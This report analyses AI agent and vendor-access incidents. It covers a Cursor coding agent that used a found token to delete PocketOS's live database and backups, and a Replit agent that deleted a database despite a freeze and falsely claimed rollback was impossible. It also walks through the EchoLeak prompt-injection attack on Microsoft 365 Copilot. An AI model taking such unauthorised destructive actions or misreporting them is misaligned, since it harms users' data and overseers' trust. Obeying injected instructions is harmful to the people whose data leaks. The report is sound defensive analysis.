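The backups were lost too, because Railway deletes a volume's backups when the volume is wiped. Its documentation warns of this and recommends exporting the data separately. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and he spent Saturday helping rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

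### Where each company could have stopped it

| Step | Who could have stopped it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts work in staging | PocketOS | Run the agent in a sandbox that cannot reach live systems |
| It meets the credential problem | Anthropic, Cursor | Train or configure the agent to report the problem and wait |
| It finds the token | PocketOS | Keep tokens out of files that the agent can read |
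| The token allows deletion | Railway, PocketOS | Railway could offer a domains-only token and show what each token allows; PocketOS could check before storing one |
| The agent sends the request | Cursor, Railway | Cursor could hold the command for a person's approval; Railway could delay the deletion |
| The backups go too | Railway, PocketOS | Railway could keep backups after their volume goes; PocketOS could keep a recent copy elsewhere |

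PocketOS had the most opportunities to prevent the loss, and Crane writes little about them in his post. His company left a powerful token in a readable file and relied on backups that its host's documentation described as vulnerable. In his defence, Crane says that nothing warned him how much the token could do. Suppliers know that small companies often trust default settings.

Railway could have prevented the loss most easily, because it already delayed deletions that customers requested through its web dashboard. Cursor was the last company that could have stopped the command before it reached Railway. Anthropic could make such actions rarer through training, but it did not run the agent, choose its permissions or hold the data.

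### What remains in dispute

Accounts differ even on the agent's job. Cape Argus (2026) reported that PocketOS used Cursor to help book cars for customers. This report probably confuses the agent's task with what PocketOS's software does, because Crane and Railway both describe a coding agent that strayed from technical work.

The argument about the token is more substantial. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control of the account and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He listed narrower options, including a token for a single project or one environment within it, and said that Crane's token had the widest access available. He conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

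Abdelwahab and Crane may have been talking about different kinds of limit. The options Abdelwahab listed for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted to restrict what it can do. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, a token limited to the live environment could have managed them, but nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that it could not also have deleted the live volume. A token that could only change domains would have been safer for this job.

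Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". But a customer had lost a volume through the same API command on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that the command deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made through the dashboard. Railway's documentation also described the deletion as permanent, so the company knew this even if Cooper did not.

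*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes a later statement to ABC News in which Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and called an old part of the API that lacked the 48-hour delay on deletions. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had since extended the delay to all deletions. But in an undated reply in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (Subham), Railway told a customer that deletions through the API or its command-line tool still took effect at once. If Railway sent that reply after April, the extension did not cover every way of deleting data.

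The lost data was probably recovered in full. By 27 April, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered it, Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the restoration as "apparently in full". Railway had kept separate disaster backups, which customers could not see. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still refers to significant data loss, but the OECD labels that text as AI-generated, and it may reflect Crane's first post. None of these accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered data with bookings that customers had made or rebuilt in the meantime.

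Crane and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two of them making contact. But Crane's post says that he tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer about recovery more than 30 hours later, a delay that limits how useful a fast recovery is to a customer.

The reports don't include Cursor's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and ABC News had asked both for comment. Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation of guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. He also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that Plan Mode had a critical bug. Plan Mode is meant to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane later wrote on X that PocketOS's agent was in Plan Mode at the time of the deletion. If so,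 Cursor has a serious fault to explain, but confirming the mode would require logs from Cursor or PocketOS.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented the answer as a confession and as evidence that Cursor's safety rules had failed.

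Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an AI model generates an answer like this from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. That conversation included the deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation, so an apology listing the broken rules was a likely response, whatever produced the original command. Models also tend to agree with their users, and Crane probably sounded displeased.

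The text of the confession gives a reason to doubt it. One rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program developers use to track changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its literal wording. The ban may have been too narrow, although the confession makes it look as if a clear ban on deletions failed.

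Railway's account confirms which command the agent sent and where it found the token, but finding out why it sent the command would take an experiment. PocketOS or Cursor could rebuild the staging environment with invented data, give the agent the same task several hundred times, and change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or the error message. If the deletions stopped when the error message became clearer, that would be better evidence of a cause than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

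In an earlier case, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software-tools company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them. A user who believes such a false statement might stop trying to recover data that still exists.

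In response, Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach the live one. This protects customers even when the agent ignores a freeze.

### Instructions and permissions

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules, and Crane says that Cursor had too. Those rules were written instructions that the model reads along with the task. They make some commands less likely, but a model can overlook an instruction, misinterpret it or give more weight to finishing the job. An instruction never to guess is especially weak because the model must recognise that it is guessing in order to follow it.

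Unlike the rules given to an agent, permissions are enforced by the system that receives its commands. Ordinary software on that system checks whether the token allows each command, and gives the same answer every time. If the token had been limited to managing domains, Railway would have refused the deletion however the agent had interpreted its rules. The limit also applies to anyone else who uses the token, including an attacker who steals it.

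If an agent attempted a disastrous deletion once in every 1,000 tasks and a company gave it 50 tasks a day, the company could expect an attempt about every 20 days. An instruction that prevented 90% of these attempts would stretch the interval to about 200 days, which is still nearly two a year. If the agent's credentials didn't allow it to delete anything, every attempt would fail.

Instructions are still needed for requirements that permissions cannot express, such as "don't make the code harder to maintain" or "ask if the request is ambiguous". Permissions also work only if someone sets them correctly. Railway's server did enforce a permission on 24 April, but the token it checked allowed the deletion.

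Approval prompts in the agent's own software fall somewhere between the two. Cursor could use ordinary code to require a person's consent before any command runs. A filter that stops only dangerous commands is less dependable because it must first recognise them. PocketOS's agent sent its request with curl, a program for transferring data over a network, which developers use for many harmless jobs. A filter that looks for familiar deletion commands could easily miss it.

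Crane similarly argued that a vendor's written rules cannot be the only layer of safety, and that enforcement must come from the systems an agent connects to. He also wanted every destructive request to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. An "are you sure?" prompt from the API would be much weaker, since an agent trying to finish its task could answer yes.

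### The same Friday with other controls

If the token had worked only for managing domains, the agent would have received an error message instead of deleting the live database. It might then have searched for another token. PocketOS would therefore need to keep all its powerful credentials away from the agent, most simply by running it in a sandbox that contained only staging credentials. This would be somewhat inconvenient whenever the agent had a legitimate reason to access something else.

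Suppose the agent had the same powerful token but Railway delayed every deletion by 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion on Friday afternoon. PocketOS might have been offline briefly but would have lost no bookings. The delay would give less protection to a database that nobody uses at weekends. If an agent deleted one at 5 p.m. on Friday, the deletion would become permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. Railway would also have to stop the agent from using its token to shorten the delay.

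A delay protects only against deletions that go through the host. In another support forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had lost data to a command run inside the database. The volume still existed, so Railway had no volume deletion to reverse. The customer asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received, and staff replied that the two cases were very different. An agent with the password to a live database can do this kind of damage without contacting the host's API.

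A separate backup would protect against both kinds of deletion. If PocketOS had exported its database every night to another provider, under a login the agent could not find, it would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of three months. Hourly exports would limit the loss to an hour. Somebody has to pay for the storage and occasionally restore a copy to check that it works.

Keeping backups with another provider also protects against the host's own actions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. Google's copies in other regions did not help, but the fund had a backup with a third party. An update to the article says that on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway itself offline.

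The same precaution makes sense outside software companies. News reports in October 2026 described a television production that had lost its edit. The files that record an edit are usually tiny compared with the footage, so a production can copy them every hour to a location where its agents have no write access.

### How often this happens

More such stories have appeared since April. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Both reports are better treated as leads to investigate than as established cases. If the first is accurate, a newer model made much the same mistake as Opus 4.6, which weakens the idea that companies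 can solve the problem by upgrading.

Nobody can calculate the rate of such incidents from these reports. Databases of AI incidents depend heavily on what people publish, so they include an incident that a founder described in a post with millions of views but omit one that a company fixed by quietly restoring a backup. They may also count an incident before anyone has investigated it. Security vendors' counts need particular care because the vendors sell protection against these incidents. To make its count useful, a vendor would have to state what qualifies as an incident, how it found and checked each one, and how many agents were running at the time.

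### How experience changes supervision

Records of ordinary use are better evidence of how people supervise agents. The earlier figures on Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which found that the most experienced users chose automatic approval about twice as often as newer ones.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or a person steps in. Anthropic suggests that beginners have less need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong.

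That can be sensible supervision, particularly for code edits that a developer can reverse, but it depends on having time to intervene. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the harmful part was a single request. Someone watching the screen would probably have understood the command only after Railway had carried it out.

The comparison does not prove that experience makes people more trusting. People who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session, and those who remain may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Experienced users may also give it different work. The figures cover one company's product, whose users are mostly programmers, so they may not apply to a clerk supervising an invoice agent.

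Anthropic also used its own model to classify the tool calls that customers' software made through its public API. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that 0.8% were irreversible, or 8,000 in every million. These figures are uncertain because Anthropic cannot see how its customers have set up their systems.

Whether an action is irreversible can also depend on a system that Anthropic does not see. In April 2026, Railway gave a PocketOS employee 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard, but an agent deleting the same volume through the API had no such window. A company that wants to relax approvals as its staff gain experience should therefore find out how each connected system handles deletions. It can let experienced developers approve code edits automatically and still withhold any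 token that can delete live data.

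## Access held by the vendor: the Salesloft Drift breach

PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in one of the company's own files. Vendors also store companies' tokens, on servers the companies cannot inspect. In August 2025, hackers used tokens stolen from one vendor, Salesloft, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies.

The tokens linked Drift to its customers' other software. Drift is an AI chatbot that Salesloft acquired in 2024, and companies typically connect it to other systems to keep track of their dealings with customers, according to The Record. The internet company Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch (Cloudflare, 2025). It had connected Drift to Salesforce, a company unrelated to Salesloft, whose online database held Cloudflare's customer contacts and support cases.

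### How a customer connects the product

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator opens Drift's settings, selects Salesforce and clicks "Connect Account", as Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes. She then logs in to Salesforce and authorises the connection. Salesforce issues tokens to Drift, which stores them on its own servers and never needs her password. This procedure follows OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another.

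An access token is a string of characters that the program attaches to each request. The string either contains a signed statement of who authorised the access, what it covers and when it ends, or is a random reference that the server uses to look up those details. The server checks that an ordinary token is valid but not who is presenting it, so anyone who copies it can use it from another computer. A strong password and a second login code don't prevent this, because the administrator already entered them when she made the connection.

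Access tokens often expire within hours, so Salesforce can also issue a refresh token, which the program exchanges for a new access token whenever the old one expires. Workato's *Salesforce*, a guide to connecting a different product, lists "Perform requests at any time" among the permissions that such a connection needs. A chat agent needs something similar to save a visitor's details at 3 a.m., when no administrator is there to log in. The connection can also keep working after a company has stopped using the product, unless someone revokes it.

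What a token allows depends partly on the user account behind it. Planhat, another vendor whose software connects to Salesforce, recommends an account with full System Administrator permissions as the easiest way to give the integration enough access, though it also lists the minimum permissions for customers who prefer them. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* (August 2026) describes a dedicated account with narrower access, which can create, read and edit company and contact records but only read user records. An administrator in a hurry has a reason to choose the broad option, because a missing permission makes the product fail on the first day and an unnecessary one causes no trouble until someone steals the token.

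Customers probably gave Drift different permissions. At Cloudflare, the connection could read the text of support cases. A chat agent that greets visitors might need to look up a contact and save a conversation, but it is harder to see why it would need to read support cases.

### From one vendor to hundreds of customers

According to Salesloft, the hackers had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connections. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the hackers got into the GitHub account.

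The dates below come from Salesloft, Cloudflare, Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the trade site Salesforce Ben, and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat intelligence staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–18 August | The hackers copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
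| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its report |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token stored in Drift may be compromised; Salesforce disables all connections to Salesloft's products |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
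| 7 September | Salesforce restores Salesloft's other connections but not Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The number that lost data probably lies between the two, because many companies never announce a breach and some of the 700 may have lost nothing.

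Salesforce said the hackers had not exploited a flaw in its core platform. They did not need to, because they had valid tokens. Larsen and colleagues found that the hackers copied large volumes of customer accounts, sales records, user details and support cases, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

At Cloudflare, the hackers first logged in on 12 August and spent several days learning how the company organised its records. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare does not ask customers to put passwords or keys in support messages, but some had pasted them in while troubleshooting. The company searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

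A business that pasted a token into a Cloudflare support message therefore depended on the security of Drift, a product it may never have heard of. It had no contract with Salesloft covering this, and it learned of the theft 16 days after it happened. Workday, the recruiting-software company, disconnected Drift on 23 August and began checking which of its own vendors used it.

In its first notices, Salesloft said that the problem affected only companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce, but Google found that the hackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. The software company Elastic had received no notification and its Salesforce data was untouched, yet its own investigation found that Drift Email had exposed one employee's email account. In its final summary, Salesloft dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, which was 16 days after the tokens were supposed to have stopped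 working. Revoking the Salesforce tokens blocked one way of reaching customers' data, but the hackers may still have had access to Salesloft's own systems.

The hackers used the tokens directly, without going through the chat agent, so the exposure came from the connected access rather than from the AI misbehaving. An ordinary web form with the same access would have exposed the same records. AI may still increase this kind of risk, because an agent that answers questions about orders, refunds and old complaints has to read more systems than a web form does. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar attack on Gainsight, a program for managing customer relationships, which began in late October, and refers to tokens for more than 200 organisations.

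### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot did depend on how the AI model behaved. Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files to answer her questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Copilot could read the files the employee could read, but could not send an email by itself. It was therefore an advisory tool by the definition used so far.

The security firm Aim Security discovered the flaw and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could email the employee about, say, the company's leave policy, and include instructions for Copilot worded as if they were meant for her. When she later asked Copilot about leave, it would find the email and follow the instructions by putting confidential information into a web address in its answer. Her software would load that address automatically, as it loads a picture, sending the information to the attacker. SecurityWeek's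 *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* notes that she did not need to open the email or click on anything.

Copilot was only advising, but displaying its answer would have leaked the information even if the employee had read the answer carefully and rejected it.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers in May and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, which is a little strong for an attack known only from researchers' tests.

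Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, counts a dozen products in which people had found similar attacks before EchoLeak. He traces them to the combination of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would prevent this kind of theft. An email assistant can hardly do its job without the first two, so it is usually best to block the third. Microsoft had tried this by blocking unapproved web addresses, but the researchers got around the block through one of Microsoft's own approved services.

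### What writing access adds

Read access can cause lasting harm because a company cannot take back information that an attacker has copied. Write access also lets an attacker change the company's records and trigger actions in its name. An attacker who changes the email address on a customer's account, as in the airline example, can take over the account.

On 14 August 2025, Salesforce announced that agents built with Agentforce, its product for building agents, would need a person's confirmation before updating a customer's contact details. On 25 August it extended the requirement to other actions, including cancelling orders, resetting passwords and adding comments to support cases. It gave prompt injection as the reason.

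Letting an agent post comments can expose private data, even though it seems harmless compared with letting it reset passwords. If an outsider can read a comment, an attacker could trick the agent into posting private data there. A read-only assistant might have no way to send that data out.

Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions can stop an attack hidden in an email, as long as that person reads the request and is not the attacker. It would not have stopped the Drift hackers from changing records if their tokens had allowed it, because they sent requests straight to Salesforce and would have bypassed the agent's confirmation step.

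### Why vendor reviews miss live permissions

Before a company buys a product like Drift, its security team usually sends the vendor a questionnaire and asks for certificates. Salesloft says its Trust Center, which now covers the combined company Clari/Salesloft, has everything a customer needs for this review. The Trust Center lists annual outside audits, annual penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and badges for privacy laws.

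These documents can show whether a vendor takes security seriously, but they describe the vendor as a whole. The permissions for each customer's connection are in that customer's Salesforce settings. Salesloft could give identical answers to a customer that had let Drift read only contacts and one that had let it read everything.

The documents also go out of date. Chen and Anwar (2026) point out in *Fortress and Gatekeeper* that vendors answer questionnaires about themselves and that certificates describe a vendor's controls at one point in time. Some SOC 2 reports cover several months, but even those describe the past. A contractual right to audit the vendor has the same weakness if the customer uses it once a year.

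A vendor's suppliers can change between reviews too. From February to May 2026, Salesloft added three subprocessors (outside firms that handle customers' data on its behalf) for services that include Drift. A customer that completed its review in January would probably not have assessed any of them.

Chen and Anwar's main example is Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used. In November 2025 someone deceived Mixpanel employees with text messages and exported data about OpenAI's users. Mixpanel learned of this on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel, but on 19 December it was still correcting its account of who was affected. An annual audit would probably not have predicted that an employee would fall for a particular message. The paper bases its theory on public documents about one incident, so it gives a plausible reason why reviews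 miss such problems but does not measure how often they do.

### Checking the access itself

A company needs an inventory of its vendor connections that records what each one can read or change, who approved it and who can switch it off. Risks that look negligible when the company approves each product can add up to a substantial one. For example, if a company has connected 40 products and each vendor independently has a 1% chance of having its tokens stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

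The inventory should include connections that employees made themselves. According to Workato, since September 2025 Salesforce has restricted apps that a customer has not formally installed. This should make such connections less common in Salesforce, but other systems may still allow them. Elastic found its exposed email account because it knew it used Drift and checked systems other than Salesforce.

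The company can then remove permissions that a product does not need. For Drift, it could create a separate Salesforce account that can read and add contacts but cannot read support cases. The chat agent might then be unable to answer questions about existing cases, and the company could decide whether that feature was worth exposing them.

A customer can also restrict where a token works. Okta, which sells login and identity software, used Drift, and the hackers tried to use its token. Salesforce rejected their requests because they came from an internet address outside the range that Okta had approved, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta has a commercial interest in promoting identity controls, but this address restriction is a feature of Salesforce.

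An address restriction would not stop hackers who sent their requests from Drift's own servers. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so a copied token is useless on another machine. Neither control would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was using its own access from its usual address.

Expiry dates limit how long a stolen token works. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials of its connected services every week. But the hackers needed only minutes to copy its support cases, and someone still inside a vendor's systems could steal the new credentials too. Expiry is more useful for connections everyone has forgotten. If tokens lapse after 30 days without use, the token for a product that the sales team tried once in March will no longer give access to the company's records in August.

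Finally, the company should test whether it can cut off a vendor's access. Salesloft could cancel Drift's OAuth tokens centrally, but customers that had connected Drift to other products with API keys, another kind of credential, had to revoke the keys themselves in each product. A customer that assumed Salesloft would handle everything could have left those connections open.

Cutting off a vendor can also disrupt work. Salesforce disabled all of Salesloft's connections, including those of the main sales platform, where investigators found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance. Customers could still make calls and send emails from the platform, but their records stopped syncing, and they could not use its deal and forecasting tools normally.

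In a short test, an administrator could revoke one token at a quiet time, confirm that Salesforce rejects it, note which tasks fail and reconnect the product. If the old token still works, or nobody can find the right settings page, the company can fix the problem before it has to stop a theft.

There seem to be no reliable public figures, from 2026 or earlier, on how many organisations carry out these checks. After the Drift breach, CyberScoop reported that many companies do not restrict addresses because the work is manual and needs help from every vendor involved. Okta adds that many software vendors do not offer the feature at all. The Gainsight attack suggests that some Salesforce customers still accepted copied tokens two months after Drift, but it does not show how many. A useful survey would ask companies when they last revoked a vendor's token and confirmed that it had stopped working,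 because almost all of them would say yes if asked only whether they "manage third-party risk".

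## When a supplier withdraws the model: OpenAI and Cursor

Suppliers can cut off companies, including some they have no contract with. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, whose coding agent had deleted PocketOS's database in April. PocketOS's agent ran on an Anthropic model, so it would have kept working, but companies whose Cursor agents ran on OpenAI's models faced a deadline of 12 November.

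SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex. The purchase therefore made Cursor, an OpenAI customer, part of a rival company.

### From cut-off to new agreement

OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also said it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra, its next model.

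OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided, and said it would not supply future models during that period. Cursor could have chosen an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. The 5% is an average across users, so it doesn't show how much the withdrawal would affect a company that used OpenAI's models for everything. OpenAI had not accused such companies of wrongdoing.

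The cut-off never took effect. On 12 November, OpenAI instead extended Cursor's access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). It gave no new end date (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*), so for the next 20 days customers could not tell how long they would have access. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep supplying the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build.

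The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement covers the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and adds stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies have not published the financial terms. OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams but did not describe it. Clubic relays speculation about other motives, such as OpenAI wanting more revenue before it lists its shares. SpaceX still owns the product, so some mix of contract terms, technical controls and money evidently settled OpenAI's August objection.

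### What Cursor's customers could do

*OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) listed three options for customers: buy access from OpenAI directly and enter their own API key in Cursor, install OpenAI's Codex agent as an extension, or switch to another developer's model. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

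The API key would have replaced only part of the service. OpenAI's help page for Cursor users said the key worked for supported chat and agent requests on the developer's own computer, but not for cloud or background agents, automations or Cursor's command-line tool. The workaround would therefore have helped least the customers who had delegated the most work to agents. A developer at her desk could have carried on much as before, but a company whose agent fixed bugs overnight would have needed another arrangement.

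European customers had little legal protection. EU rules let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the rules don't protect customers whose provider stops supplying them. Nobody has ruled on whether the rules cover access to an AI model.

OpenAI and Cursor later reached a deal, so a company that rebuilt its agents in September paid for work it didn't need. A company that did nothing kept its models, but it could not have known in September that there would be a deal.

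### Changed, retired, suspended or cut off

A commercial dispute is only one reason why a model may stop doing a company's work. The table compares it with three others.

| Event | What the customer organisation sees | Likely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change of behaviour | The agent keeps working but makes some decisions differently | None, or a notice that nobody reads |
| Planned retirement | Requests fail from a published date, or go to a newer model | Often months |
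| Safety suspension | The agent stops or loses some of its abilities | Little or none |
| Commercial cut-off | Access ends on a date that depends on a contract | Whatever the contract gives |

A model change that the supplier doesn't announce is the hardest to notice because nothing breaks. If an advisory tool starts recommending more refunds, the staff who approve them may see the difference. An agent that issues refunds on its own could issue extra refunds for weeks before the total looks odd.

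Retiring a model can have the same effect. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December Google would automatically send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. The customer's software would keep running, so a company that missed Google's announcement would have a different model making its decisions without knowing it.

OpenAI's retired models stop working. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and several related models on 11 December 2026, after which requests for them return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) stop working on the same day. A model's retirement date can also depend on where a company buys it, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude.

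A safety suspension is much harder to plan for. One followed the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A company that had already moved an agent to Fable 5 would have had to switch models or wait, while one still using an older model might not have noticed. It is unclear how many paying customers the suspension interrupted.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, in a statement quoted by Press Trust of India. Inference means running a trained model, so the pause could have covered customers' agents. The Associated Press described a pause in training, which would not have affected customers. That reading seems more likely, because stopping customers' agents would have been a much bigger event, but OpenAI's wording allows either.

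Suppliers can also limit an agent without stopping it. In late November OpenAI corrected a billing error that had undercounted use of its newest models. Malik reports in *OpenAI Says Billing Error Let Users Get More Usage* that subscribers would now reach their limits 40% faster on Astra. If the same work uses 1.4 times as much of the allowance, a team that used to run out after 20 days would run out after about 14.

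### Eighteen days without the system

Suppose two companies each receive 3,000 cases a day. One has 60 staff who each handle 50 cases a day with an advisory tool. The other has an agent that handles nearly all of them and ten staff who deal with exceptions. Both companies lose their AI system for 18 days. Without it, a person can handle 40 cases a day.

| | Company with an advisory tool | Company with an agent |
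|---|---|---|
| Cases handled each day | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 10 × 40 = 400 |
| Daily shortfall | 600 | 2,600 |
| Backlog after 18 days | 10,800 | 46,800 |
| Age of the oldest waiting case | 3.6 days | 15.6 days |

The ages are based on staff taking cases in the order they arrive. By the end, the ten staff have handled the 7,200 cases that arrived in the first 2.4 days, and everyone who wrote later is still waiting.

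The second company's staff may not manage 40 cases each, because they have spent their time on exceptions and may not have handled an ordinary case for a year. If they manage 30 each, the backlog grows to 48,600.

The company with the agent could recover sooner once the system returns, although that would do little for customers whose problems could not wait. Sixty people handling 50 cases each a day can only keep up with new arrivals, so their backlog of 10,800 will not shrink without overtime or extra staff. An agent that can handle 6,000 cases a day would clear its backlog of 46,800 in about 16 days while also handling new cases, provided the supplier's usage limits allow it.

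The order of work therefore matters. If 300 of the 3,000 daily cases are urgent, ten people can handle all 300 and 100 others. But they have to find the urgent cases first, and if the agent had been sorting the incoming messages, they need another way to sort them.

### Notice, replacements and people

Long notice gives a company time to replace a model before it becomes unavailable. This works well for retirements if the notice reaches the right person. In Cursor's case, the notice came under a contract its customers had not seen. A customer's own contract should require the agent vendor to pass on any notice from a model developer within a few days, and to keep the tested model running until the notice period ends.

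Advance notice terms don't help when a suspension takes effect the same day. The vendor cannot promise access to a model that its developer has switched off, but it can promise to inform the customer quickly, charge no fees while the agent is down, and provide the prompts, logs and settings the customer needs to move elsewhere. A customer could also ask for the right to leave with a refund if the vendor changes owner, much as OpenAI had a right to cancel when Cursor changed owner.

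A second model can reduce the backlog more than extra staff. If the company with the agent kept 20 people instead of ten, its backlog after 18 days would be 7,200 smaller, at 39,600. If it could switch to another model after five days, the backlog would stop growing at 13,000. The second model should come from a different developer, since a commercial cut-off could remove all of one developer's models at once, and the agent vendor must support it.

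Switching that quickly is safe only if the company has already tested the replacement. Some differences show up immediately. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-5 mini, uses a different interface for calling other software and costs four times as much for input, according to TecAdmin. An agent built for the old interface might fail on its first request.

Differences that are harder to notice can do more harm. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent passed 150 of every 1,000 supplier queries to a clerk, and a new model passes on only 60. The new model may be more capable, or it may be worse at recognising disputes and now answer 90 queries it should have left to the clerk. Either way, the process would look faster. Someone has to read the queries the new model handled itself to find out which explanation is right.

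The old agent's record doesn't show how its replacement will perform. If a company stopped reviewing a task after 300 clean audits, those audits tested only the old model with its particular prompts and settings. The company should restore human review when it changes the model and relax it only after new audits.

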